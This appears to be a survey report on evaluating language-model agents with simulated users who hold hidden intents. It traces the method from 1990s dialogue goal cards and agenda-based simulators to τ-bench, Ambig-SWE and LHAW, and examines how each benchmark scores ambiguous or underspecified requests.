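# Simulated users with hidden intents as ground truth for ambiguous agent tasks

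## Why ambiguous tasks need an intent known in advance

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, querying databases or running code. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each result. Most benchmarks state every task in full, but people who use agents often leave things out, and a growing number of benchmarks now test how agents handle vague requests. The usual method is to write down the user's full goal first, give it to a second program that simulates the user, and show the agent only a shortened or vaguer version.

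Even a request as short as "list our top customers" shows why the intent must be known in advance. The request doesn't specify a period or what "top" means. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, uses a nearly identical example, in which "top" could mean by revenue or by count. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) gives the similar example of "top performers from last year", where the ranking could use sales volume, performance ratings or customer satisfaction, and "last year" could mean the calendar or fiscal year. An analyst asked for top customers could produce half a dozen different lists and defend each one. A grader can check the sums but cannot tell, from the request and the list alone, whether this is the list the sales manager wanted.

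### Scoring when a request has several readings

Most of the terms in this paragraph appear in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and the stricter pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Benchmarks usually score programming tasks with hidden unit tests, which are small programs that check the agent's code and that the agent never sees. When no program can check the result, benchmark builders often use a language model as a judge, with written criteria.

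All of these measures depend on someone having already defined success. Anthropic therefore advises builders to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It gives the example of a task that requires a script but doesn't specify a file path. The tests check for the script at one particular path, so the agent fails through no fault of its own.

This has happened on a large scale with SWE-bench, which takes real issue reports from open-source Python projects and scores an agent's code change with tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) already listed vague issue descriptions and overly specific tests among its problems, and offered a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 cleaned-up tasks, chosen because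 one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, and nobody audited the rest in the same way. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, at about 30%.

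One response is to discard the ambiguous tasks. This makes sense for measuring programming skill, but not for studying how agents handle vague requests, because it removes the tasks needed for the study.

Another response is to accept any reasonable reading. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that translate questions into database queries. The standard metric runs the system's query and a reference query and checks whether their outputs match. ROSE first has a language model judge, without seeing the reference, whether the query answers the question. A second model then uses the reference to challenge that verdict, and may conclude that the query is wrong, that the reference is wrong, or that both are valid readings. On 585 expert-labelled cases, ROSE's agreement with the experts was 80% by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, compared with 26%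 for the standard metric. The test set may make ROSE look somewhat better than it is, because it includes only cases on which two experts agreed, and experts probably disagree more often on cases with several readings.

A scorer that accepts any reasonable reading of "list our top customers" could pass both a ranking by revenue and a ranking by number of orders. This is fair to the agent, but a sales manager who wanted the revenue ranking and received the other still has the wrong list, and an agent that asked which ranking to use gets no credit for asking. To give that credit, the scorer needs one reading specified as the intended one.

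### Four roles and three agents

A benchmark with a planted intent has four roles. The experimenter first writes the intent. For the customer list, it might be to rank customers by revenue for last quarter, leave out resellers and deliver a spreadsheet. The experimenter also derives an answer key from the intent, here the correct rows in the correct order and the file type. The simulated user, today usually a language model, receives the intent and instructions about what it may reveal. The agent receives the bare request, access to the sales database and a way to ask the user questions. The judge decides whether the finished work is good, and may be a program that compares the work with the answer key, a language model or a person. The judge may or may not see the planted intent. A judge without it resembles the overseer in "sandwiching" experiments, who lacks some knowledge that the experimenters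 have.

The simulated user's part can be very simple. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the prompt contains the words "You know what you meant", followed by the original question, the intended reading, and an instruction to dismiss any question that this background cannot answer. In one example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, the request is to send a friend the user's share of last night's show tickets. The hidden details are the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the amount, 85 dollars. The agent asks which friend and gets the name, then asks how much and gets the amount. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), which deals with database requests much like the customer list, the simulated user draws its answers from an annotated correct query. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) requires the simulated user to release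 only the piece of information that a question matches.

Suppose three agents receive the request for top customers. The first counts orders over the past twelve months, including resellers, and puts a table in the chat. The second ranks customers by last quarter's revenue, happens to leave out the resellers, and produces a spreadsheet without asking any questions. The third asks which measure, period and format to use and whether to leave out any accounts, gets four short answers, and builds the same spreadsheet as the second.

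The table of orders would be hard to fault without the planted intent, but judged against that intent it fails, while both spreadsheets pass. However, scoring only the finished work still gives an agent that made a lucky guess the same mark as one that asked careful questions.

Repeated trials can help expose guessing, depending on the metric. If, for illustration, each of the four details has two equally likely values and the guesser picks blindly every time, it gets all four right in about 6% of trials (1 in 16). Its chance of passing at least once is about 18% in three trials (pass@3) and 48% in ten (pass@10), so more trials make it look more competent. Its chance of passing three trials out of three (pass^3) is roughly 1 in 4,000. Real agents tend to favor customary readings rather than guess blindly, so an experimenter who plants the most common reading gives more unearned passes than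 one who plants an unusual one.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, try to detect luck directly. After each turn of the conversation, they have the agent rank 15 candidate versions of the task in a separate thread. One candidate is the true task, and for some models they also collect confidence scores. They sort runs into four outcomes by the agent's correctness and confidence when it stops asking: confidently correct, lucky correct, confidently wrong and honestly uncertain. The agent that counted orders would probably count as confidently wrong. The guesser would count as lucky correct if its confidence scores were spread over several candidates. If it never considered another reading, it would count as confidently correct, even though it had no more evidence for its choice. The method therefore detects luck only when it shows in the agent's own scores.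 The line between confident and uncertain is also relative, since Dai and colleagues draw it at the median of all runs.

### Misreading a task and failing to carry it out

A fourth agent might ask all the right questions and then count cancelled invoices as revenue. It would fail against the answer key, just like the agent that counted orders, but that agent needs to ask more questions, while this one needs to handle invoices more carefully.

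Dai and colleagues separate identifying a task from doing it by scoring only whether the agent has identified the intended task, before it does any work. On fully specified shopping tasks, their fourteen models scored between 81% and 88%. When the simulated user opened with a very abstract wish, the models put the intended product first among the 15 candidates only 22% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 8% to 54%. The two measures are not on the same scale, so the size of the drop means little. The spread is better evidence because it shows that models about equally good at doing the task differed a great deal in identifying it.

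A simpler way to draw the same distinction is to give the agent the same task with and without the missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) runs each programming task with the full issue, with a shortened issue, and with the shortened issue plus a simulated user who has the full one. If an agent fails even with the full issue, asking the user questions would not solve its problem.

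### Several valid readings, or something missing

So far "ambiguous" has covered two situations that Pu and colleagues distinguish. In semantic ambiguity, a request has several valid interpretations, and each leads to a different but potentially complete answer. In underspecification, the request lacks critical information, and the agent cannot succeed without it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a request underspecified if it lacks information that an expert would need to produce a successful solution.

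"List our top customers" looks like semantic ambiguity, because the agent can produce a respectable list under any reading. If the request adds "and send it to the new regional lead", and no company file names that person, it is underspecified, because the agent cannot send anything until somebody supplies the name. The distinction is less firm than the definitions suggest. Pu and colleagues themselves classify the top-customers request as underspecified because it lacks a constraint. One possible reason is that the user wants resellers left out, but no ordinary reading of "top" excludes them. The agent can produce a complete list without knowing this, but could match the wanted list only by luck. Once an experimenter plants a single intent, every choice the request leaves open counts as missing information when the result is compared with the answer key.

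That conversion is not always fair to the agent. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) argue in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that users often leave a choice open on purpose. Someone who asks for the relationship between two data columns may accept any standard measure of correlation and prefer not to hear about the options. Gomm and colleagues would call a request uncooperative only if it gives no basis for any sensible choice, like "What is the average temperature?" with no place named. If the sales manager did not mind about the format, an agent scored against a key that requires a spreadsheet could lose marks for using discretion the manager had given it. An experimenter can avoid this by including in the hidden intent only the details that matter and leaving the rest unscored, but someone still has to decide which details matter.

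### In what sense the intent is ground truth

Researchers call the planted intent "ground truth". In most of science, that term means something that somebody has observed, but here the intent is true because the experimenters define it. For example, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) strips words such as "black" or "leather" from the instructions for some shopping tasks and labels the tasks that were changed. These labels are the ground truth for whether the agent should have asked for clarification. They are certain to match what the experimenters did, but they are not based on observing a shopper. Similarly, the customer list should exclude resellers because the experimenter wrote that it should.

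Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their own vague issues, even though plenty of natural ones existed, because a naturally vague issue has no verified full specification. Without one, nobody could tell whether an agent improved after asking questions because it recovered the missing information or for some other reason. They state that their simulated user is meant to supply information, not to imitate real users.

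The user's intent is known for certain as written, but the answer key may still misrepresent it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service conversations, requires the final state of the database to be identical to one fixed outcome and the agent's replies to contain all the required information. Anthropic reports that one of its models failed a flight-booking task from the benchmark's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the key allowed for.

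Simulated users can behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, and found that the simulated users gave more information up front and pushed back less often when things went wrong. A real sales manager might answer "the usual ones" when asked about accounts, or lose patience before the fourth question. Success with a simulated user therefore shows only that the agent can handle that simulated user, and claims about people need separate evidence.

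It is also unclear how often real users have such an intent. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *UserBench* that people often make a request before they have fully formed the goal behind it. The sales manager may not have thought about resellers until one appears at the top of the list. In that case the manager had what this report calls an unformed intent, and there was no hidden preference for the agent to uncover. The simulated users in *UserBench* reveal their preferences gradually but have them from the start. Dai and colleagues concede a related gap in their comparison with people. Their participants described purchases they had already made, so the study could not check how the simulated user behaves when the wish is still abstract.

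## Goal cards and agendas in dialogue research

Dialogue researchers fixed users' goals in advance long before language models played the users. In the 1990s, several groups built telephone systems that gave out train times, but had trouble comparing them because no two conversations took the same course. One common method compared a system's replies with a prepared list of reference answers. These answers were tied to one way of holding the conversation, so they were of little use for a system that asked its questions differently.

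### Scoring the outcome of a conversation

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed scoring a dialogue by the information the user and the system had exchanged by the end, whatever route they took. Each user is a person acting out a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. The scenario's key lists four attributes and their correct values: departure city (Torino), arrival city (Milano), part of the day (evening) and departure time (8 pm). The user has to give the system the first three, and the system has to supply the fourth.

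Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two train systems. One checks each detail with a separate yes-or-no question and takes 23 utterances, while the other includes its checks in the next question and takes 10. Both conversations match the key, so they count as equally successful.

Over many conversations, the success score is kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the keys, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In a worked example with invented figures, the slower system gets 79.5% of the values right and the faster one 59%. P(E) is 7.9% for both, so their kappas are 0.777 and 0.555.

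The method also includes penalties, such as for the number of utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. Walker and colleagues use regression to find the weights for success and penalties that best predict how satisfied users say they are. In their invented data for 16 users, misunderstandings weigh about twice as much as success, and the faster system scores higher despite getting more values wrong. The example shows how a system could do better against the key and still please its users less, though it isn't evidence about real passengers.

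The key also does not distinguish a good solution from a better one. As Walker and colleagues acknowledge, a system that suggests a slow local train gets the same success score as one that suggests an express, if both trains fit the scenario. The key does not record this difference, though a passenger would probably care about it.

### A simulated user with a goal and a stack

PARADISE needs people to act out the scenarios. That became impractical when researchers began to train dialogue systems by trial and error, which takes thousands of conversations. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user that could supply those conversations. In one training run of 60,000 simulated conversations, the dialogue system's performance levelled off after about 25,000.

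This simulated user doesn't produce sentences. It communicates in dialogue acts, which are short codes for what a speaker is doing, such as `inform(food=Chinese)` or `request(phone)`. It has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, which describe the place the user wants, and requests, which are the facts the user wants to learn about it. The agenda is a stack of acts that the user still has to perform, with the most urgent on top. A conversation runs as follows:

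1. The program draws a random goal from the system's database. It turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom of the stack.
2. The user pops one or more acts off the top, and these make up its turn. The program draws the number at random, usually a small one.
3. The system replies, and the program updates the goal. It fills in any requested facts that the reply contains. It may also add a constraint, change one or drop one, with probabilities that the experimenter sets.
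4. Each item in the reply pushes one act onto the stack. A question pushes an answer, for example, and a mistake pushes a correction.
5. The program removes duplicates, empty acts and requests that the system has already answered. The user then pops its next acts.

Schatzmann and colleagues give an example about a bar that serves beer. The table below applies the same rules to an invented restaurant search. The user starts with two constraints (Chinese food and the west of town) and two requests (the restaurant's name and phone number).

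| What the system has just done | Agenda after the update, top first | What the user pops |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the user | `inform(food=Chinese)`, `inform(area=west)`, `request(name)`, `request(phone)`, `bye()` | The first act, asking for Chinese food |
| Misheard the food as Japanese and asked for a price range | `negate(food=Chinese)`, `inform(price=cheap)`, `inform(area=west)`, `request(name)`, `request(phone)`, `bye()` | The first act, correcting the food to Chinese |
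| Accepted the correction and asked for the area | `inform(area=west)`, `inform(price=cheap)`, `request(name)`, `request(phone)`, `bye()` | The first two acts, asking for somewhere cheap in the west |
| Reported that no restaurant matches | `inform(price=dontcare)`, `request(name)`, `request(phone)`, `bye()` | The first act, dropping the price limit |
| Offered a restaurant called Golden House | `request(phone)`, `bye()` | The first act, asking for the phone number |

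In the second row, the system's reply contains a mistake and a question, so it pushes two acts. The user corrects the mistake first and leaves the answer about price for the next turn. In the third row, the question about the area pushes a second copy of `inform(area=west)`, and the program removes the duplicate. The user then pops two acts at once. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), which restates the method, notes that this works only if the acts are of the same type or the designer has defined compound acts. In the last row, the offer includes the name, so the request for it is removed. Once the system gives the phone number, only the goodbye is left.

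The user's goal changes twice in this conversation. The user had no price limit until the system asked about one, and dropped it when nothing matched. In Schatzmann and colleagues' own example, the price also appears only after the system asks. Their simulated user could therefore acquire a preference during the conversation, which is a simple version of an unformed intent.

Schatzmann and colleagues tested the trained system with 40 people, who each had to find a particular kind of bar, hotel or restaurant in a fictitious town. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), although its speech recognizer had a word error rate of about 30%. This is good evidence that the simulated user was adequate for training a system, at least on tasks that all had a solution, but weaker evidence that it behaved like a person, because a crude simulation may be enough to train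 a system to ask for the area and the price. Schatzmann and colleagues had set the simulated user's probabilities by hand. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, a follow-up, describes training them on real conversations as the next step.

### Goal cards for crowd workers

Goals divided into constraints and requests also worked as instructions for people. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written conversations in which one crowd worker played a tourist and another played a clerk with access to a database. The tourist worked from a goal card, which a program wrote by drawing attributes at random from the database and putting them into sentences.

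The goal on one card is to book a four-star hotel with free wifi in the centre of Cambridge, for three people and five nights from Monday. The worker must also book a table for the same group at 18:30 at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, and get the reference numbers of both bookings. Budzianowski and colleagues showed workers the card in stages, depending on how many turns had passed, to avoid overloading them. This presumably also kept workers from stating every requirement in the first message.

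The same card lists British food as a fallback if no Australasian restaurant fits. By design, the program gave some cards constraints that nothing in the database could satisfy. When the clerk reported that nothing matched, the tourist moved on to the fallback. The tourist then seems to change their mind, but the experimenters wrote both wishes in advance and know which one applies, so the switch is easier to score than a real change of mind.

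MultiWOZ scores task completion in two ways. Inform measures whether the system offered a suitable place or service, and Success measures whether it also supplied all the requested facts. Budzianowski and colleagues' best baseline scored 71.3% on Inform and 61.0% on Success. They gave it a correct record of the tourist's requests so far, so misunderstanding the tourist could not lower its scores.

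The baseline also replied only to recorded conversations, in which the tourist's next message was already fixed. If it asked a useful question that the clerk in the recording hadn't asked, it got no answer. An agent can't earn credit for good questions in this kind of test, because that requires a user who responds.

### Validating simulated users

Researchers could not agree on how to tell a good simulated user from a bad one. In *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, Pietquin and Hastie (2012) compared the existing metrics on eight desired features and found that none had all eight. These features included consistency with recorded conversations, the ability to produce new ones, and the ability to predict how a dialogue system would perform with real people.

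Some of the simplest metrics measure how often the simulated user does what a real user did at the same point in a recorded conversation. They penalize any behavior missing from the recordings, although producing new conversations is one of the main reasons to build a simulator.

Another metric, the Cramér–von Mises divergence, compares only the scores, not what happens in the conversations. It measures the difference between the distribution of scores a system gets with real users and the distribution it gets with simulated ones, as a number between 0 and 1. This suits a benchmark, whose purpose is to predict how well systems will do. However, a simulated user could produce the right scores while behaving unlike any real customer.

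A metric called SUPER penalizes a simulated user for doing things that real users never do in the same context and for leaving out things that they do, and it rewards moderate variety. It has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how well the simulated user predicts a system's performance. Pietquin and Hastie considered these two metrics the closest to what they wanted.

A more direct test is to train a system on the simulated user and then try the system on people, as Schatzmann and colleagues did. Pietquin and Hastie point out that this requires the real users whom the simulation was supposed to replace. They proposed inferring users' goals from recorded conversations and scoring simulated users by that standard, but had not solved the problem that satisfaction differs from person to person. Four years later, *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) still reported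 that a widely accepted metric was hard to find.

### A written instruction in place of the stack

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden goal and the focus on outcomes but replaced the stack with a paragraph of instructions to a language model. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. According to the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

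The agent has no access to this information. It has tools for reading and changing the store's database, and it must follow a written company policy that allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. The bottle cost $54.04, and the other amount in the answer key is $41.64, so she should return the bottle. This outcome depends on the policy as well as her intent, because without the policy she could have had both.

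The agent passes only if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both amounts. This scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated user may choose a different one each time, and the final database will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a first version of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. They still traced four of 40 failed retail conversations they examined to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

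The scoring can also pass an agent that broke the rules. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without Mei's confirmation violates the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. Retail agents may not need the policy much. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have more arbitrary rules. The airline scores are therefore better evidence that an agent follows company rules.

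A language model words its messages differently each time, so researchers can repeat a task with the same goal and get a new conversation. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, they estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17%. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested in 2024, had a pass^8 below 25% in retail.

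### Users who can act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks in which the user must act too. For example, a customer might have no mobile data. The simulated user has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of a mock phone. The agent can't operate the phone itself, so it must guide the user through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Walker and colleagues had already applied their method to a similar task, in which a system told a person which switches to move and which wire to add to repair a circuit.

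Barres and colleagues build the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code to create it, code to fix it and code to check the result. For airplane mode, the first switches it on, the second switches it off, and the third checks that the phone has service. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms that each task stays unsolved until every fix is made, so nobody has to search for ambiguities by hand.

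In the telecom tasks, only the checks on the final state count toward the score. The airline and retail tasks keep the two checks from τ-bench, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes.

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user, giving the agent control of the phone. Success rates were around 20% higher than when the agent had to work through the user. This run serves the same purpose as the fully specified issues in *Ambig-SWE*.

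The telecom user was also more reliable. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16%, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% for the retail user in τ-bench. They credit the tools, which limit what the user can do and let it read the phone's state. That is plausible, but the telecom user also has an easier role, since it only reports a fault and follows directions, while Mei Davis has to weigh two options and remember to ask for two amounts. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

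### What prompting gave up

In the 2007 simulator, an experimenter could inspect the user's state at any turn and see which details were still on the stack. The number of acts popped per turn controlled how much the user volunteered, and explicit probabilities controlled when it gave up a constraint. In τ-bench, the user's state is just the instruction and the conversation so far, with no separate record of what the user has revealed. Only the wording of the instruction discourages the user from revealing everything at once.

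The simulated user also has no rule requiring it to check an offer against its goal. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the user wants a less bright lamp with a particular power source, but accepts the agent's recommendation without checking either feature. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers are careless too, and that agents should cope with them. This is a fair defense of the benchmark as a test of customer service. It is less convincing for a test of whether the agent can discover a planted intent, because a user who approves the wrong lamp has misled the agent about that intent.

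*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes writing the old rules as labor-intensive and error-prone, with many special cases even in a simple restaurant search. A list of attributes and values also has no obvious place for a preference like Mei's, which depends on what the policy allows and which option saves more. A language model can accept such a preference written as an ordinary sentence.

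Some simulators combine the two approaches. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, an agenda determines the dialogue act and a neural network puts it into words. *ARGUS* (2026) uses this arrangement again, with a language model maintaining the agenda. In the first phase, the model updates a stack of tasks and a pool of conditions through a fixed set of operations, and may not write dialogue. A condition is an instruction that takes effect once the agent behaves in a certain way, and the model can activate at most one per turn. In the second phase, a separate module turns the updated state into the user's next message.

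## Removing details from tasks that already have an answer key

Writing hidden goals by hand is slow, as the repeated revisions of τ-bench's instructions showed. The most common way to build a benchmark of vague requests avoids most of this work. The builder takes an existing benchmark that has fully specified tasks and tests, and removes information from each request. The agent gets the vague request, the simulated user gets the original, and the existing tests serve as the answer key. In the customer list example, the builder would start with a fully detailed request and cut it to "list our top customers".

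### Shortened bug reports

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built *Ambig-SWE* in this way from all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o summarize each issue so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it from the summary. They then ran the three settings outlined in the first section. In the Full setting, the agent gets the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden setting, it gets only the summary. In the Interaction setting, it gets the summary and can interact with a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, that has the original issue, the discussion and the paths of the files that need to change.

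According to one summary, code called `InheritDocstrings` fails to handle properties. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where this code was, and the simulated user gave the path `astropy/utils/misc.py`. Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds, and the user said it didn't have that information.

Every model did significantly better in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, and significantly worse than in the Full setting. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 62% of the issues, Qwen 3 Coder 55%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 40%, Claude Haiku 3.5 28%, DeepSeek-V2 7% and Llama 3.1 70B 5%. These rates combine Vijayvargiya and colleagues' separate figures for issues on which the agent did and did not obtain file paths. Elsewhere they give 41.8% for Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen, which does not fit the separate figures. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are mainly of historical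 interest.

The Full setting is not a strict upper limit, because only the simulated user has the file paths. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained the paths and 38% of the others. But it obtained them on only 9% of issues and chose when to ask, so the issues may have differed in other ways. Qwen did slightly worse with the paths than without them. In its transcripts, it receives a file's location and then searches the code for the file anyway.

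### Share of the Full score and share of the gap

Vijayvargiya and colleagues write in one place that Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of the performance in the Full setting, and in another that they recovered up to 80% of the performance gap. These are different quantities. If F, H and I are an agent's scores in the Full, Hidden and Interaction settings, then:

share of the Full score = I / F

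share of the gap closed = (I − H) / (F − H)

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 issues in the Full setting, 23 in the Hidden setting and 40 in the Interaction setting. Its Interaction score is 80% of its Full score (40/50), but it has closed only 63% of the gap between Hidden and Full (17/27). Its Interaction score is also 74% higher than its Hidden score (17/23), and the "up to 74%" in the paper's abstract is likewise an improvement relative to the Hidden score.

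Vijayvargiya and colleagues' other figures for individual models are shares of the Full score: 89% for Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. The 80% is therefore probably a share of the Full score too. In the example, an agent that learned nothing from its questions would still reach 46% of its Full score, because it could solve 23 issues without asking any. Its share of the gap would be zero, so the share of the gap is the better measure of what the questions achieved.

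### Agents rarely ask unless told to

The Interaction scores do not measure whether an agent would notice that something was missing, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues told it in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that it should ask for them. Without that instruction, the agents went ahead on most issues without asking anything. Even the instruction was not enough to make Qwen ask, so the researchers added a compulsory stage in which it could only write questions.

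In a separate experiment, they tested whether agents notice missing details. Each agent received either an original issue or a summary, chosen at random, and could decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, the agent was instructed to ask if anything was unclear. With a strong prompt, it was told that its success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Summaries it asked nothing about, neutral prompt | Summaries it asked nothing about, strong prompt | Complete issues it asked about, strong prompt |
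|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt came close to asking questions when, and only when, it needed to. Llama asked about nearly every issue, including complete ones, while DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may be unfair to agents that read the code before deciding what to ask.

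Newer models still differ widely in how often they ask the user for missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and an optional tool for asking the user. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Not asking wasn't always a mistake, because agents could complete some of these tasks without the missing detail. *CONTRA* (2026), which uses even newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

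### How the summaries differ from naturally vague issues

The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* contain on average only 18% of the words in the original issue and 8.5% of its named entities. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real issues that annotators had judged too vague. The real issues more often contained code, error messages, file references, steps for reproducing the problem, links and unfinished sentences. Some were as bare as the summaries, such as a SymPy request that says only that "ASCII printing for Singularity Functions is needed".

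Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not use the real vague issues because these have no verified complete version. With artificial ones, the missing information is easier to measure, but agents can also notice it more easily. An agent that asks no questions about a one-paragraph summary might do even worse with a real report that includes an error message and looks complete.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) starts from only the issue's title. A language model turns the title into an opening request and then removes any critical details. The researchers checked the requests by hand and had to change only 13% of them. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes 56 issues, leaving out file paths, function names and developers' hints. Instead of running tests, it measures how closely the agent's code matches the original fix, so a correct fix written differently can score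 lower.

All of these benchmarks use public issues, so a model may have seen the original issue and its fix during training and may know the details that were removed from the request. In one Hidden run, Qwen recited internet standards on two-digit years and correctly guessed the required change without exploring much of the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say this may reflect strong training in software standards, and they mention leaked data as one possible reason for high Hidden scores in general. Either would reduce how much a model could gain by asking questions.

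### Choosing which detail to remove

A summary removes many details at once, so it is hard to tell which one an agent needed. *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues' method, removes one or two details at a time. It has produced 285 incomplete variants of tasks from three benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of software tools), 85 from TheAgentCompany (a simulated software company), and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro.

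A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits the request into segments and sorts them into four kinds. A goal is what to produce, a constraint is a rule or limit, an input is where the data comes from, and context is background knowledge such as jargon. The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task would go wrong if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give a priority:

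priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One task is to create a payroll file from attendance records. The name of the output file has a criticality of 1 because the tests check for it, and a guessability of 0 because the agent can't find it anywhere, so its priority is 1. The name of the attendance file also has a criticality of 1, but its guessability is 0.5 because the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5. A detail that any agent would assume by default has a priority of 0.

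The model can then obscure a segment in three ways. Pu and colleagues illustrate them with a task to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and center all values horizontally.

| Method | Color instruction | Alignment instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Change the color of the header cells | Make sure the values are in their cells |
| Vaguify | Use a specific shade of blue | Make sure the values are centered |
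| Genericize | Use an appropriate color | Make sure the values are suitably aligned |

On TheAgentCompany, agents struggled most with vaguified tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 19.2% of vaguified variants, compared with 27.5% of genericized variants and 29.6% of variants with details deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent guesses confidently when it reads a vague phrase, but may notice when a detail is missing altogether.

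Gomm and colleagues' objection about choices left open on purpose applies to the generic wording, since a person who asks for "an appropriate color" seems to accept any sensible one. The released variants avoid this problem by only deleting details.

### Sorting the variants by trial

A model may wrongly judge a detail to be critical, so Pu and colleagues run agents on each variant several times. They record how often the agent succeeds and how many different end states it reaches. An end state is the list of checkpoints the agent passed and failed.

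| Class | Successful trials | Different end states |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any number |
| Divergent | At least one | More than one |
| Benign | At least one | One |
| New task | None | One |

A variant is classed as a "new task" when the removal produces a different but complete request. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" cut to "Find me all users". An agent that lists every user fulfills the new request but always fails the original tests. Pu and colleagues discard these variants.

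The definitions overlap as written, because a variant on which every trial fails in the same way is both outcome-critical and a new task. Trials with the same end state may also have given different answers, since two different wrong answers can fail the same checkpoints.

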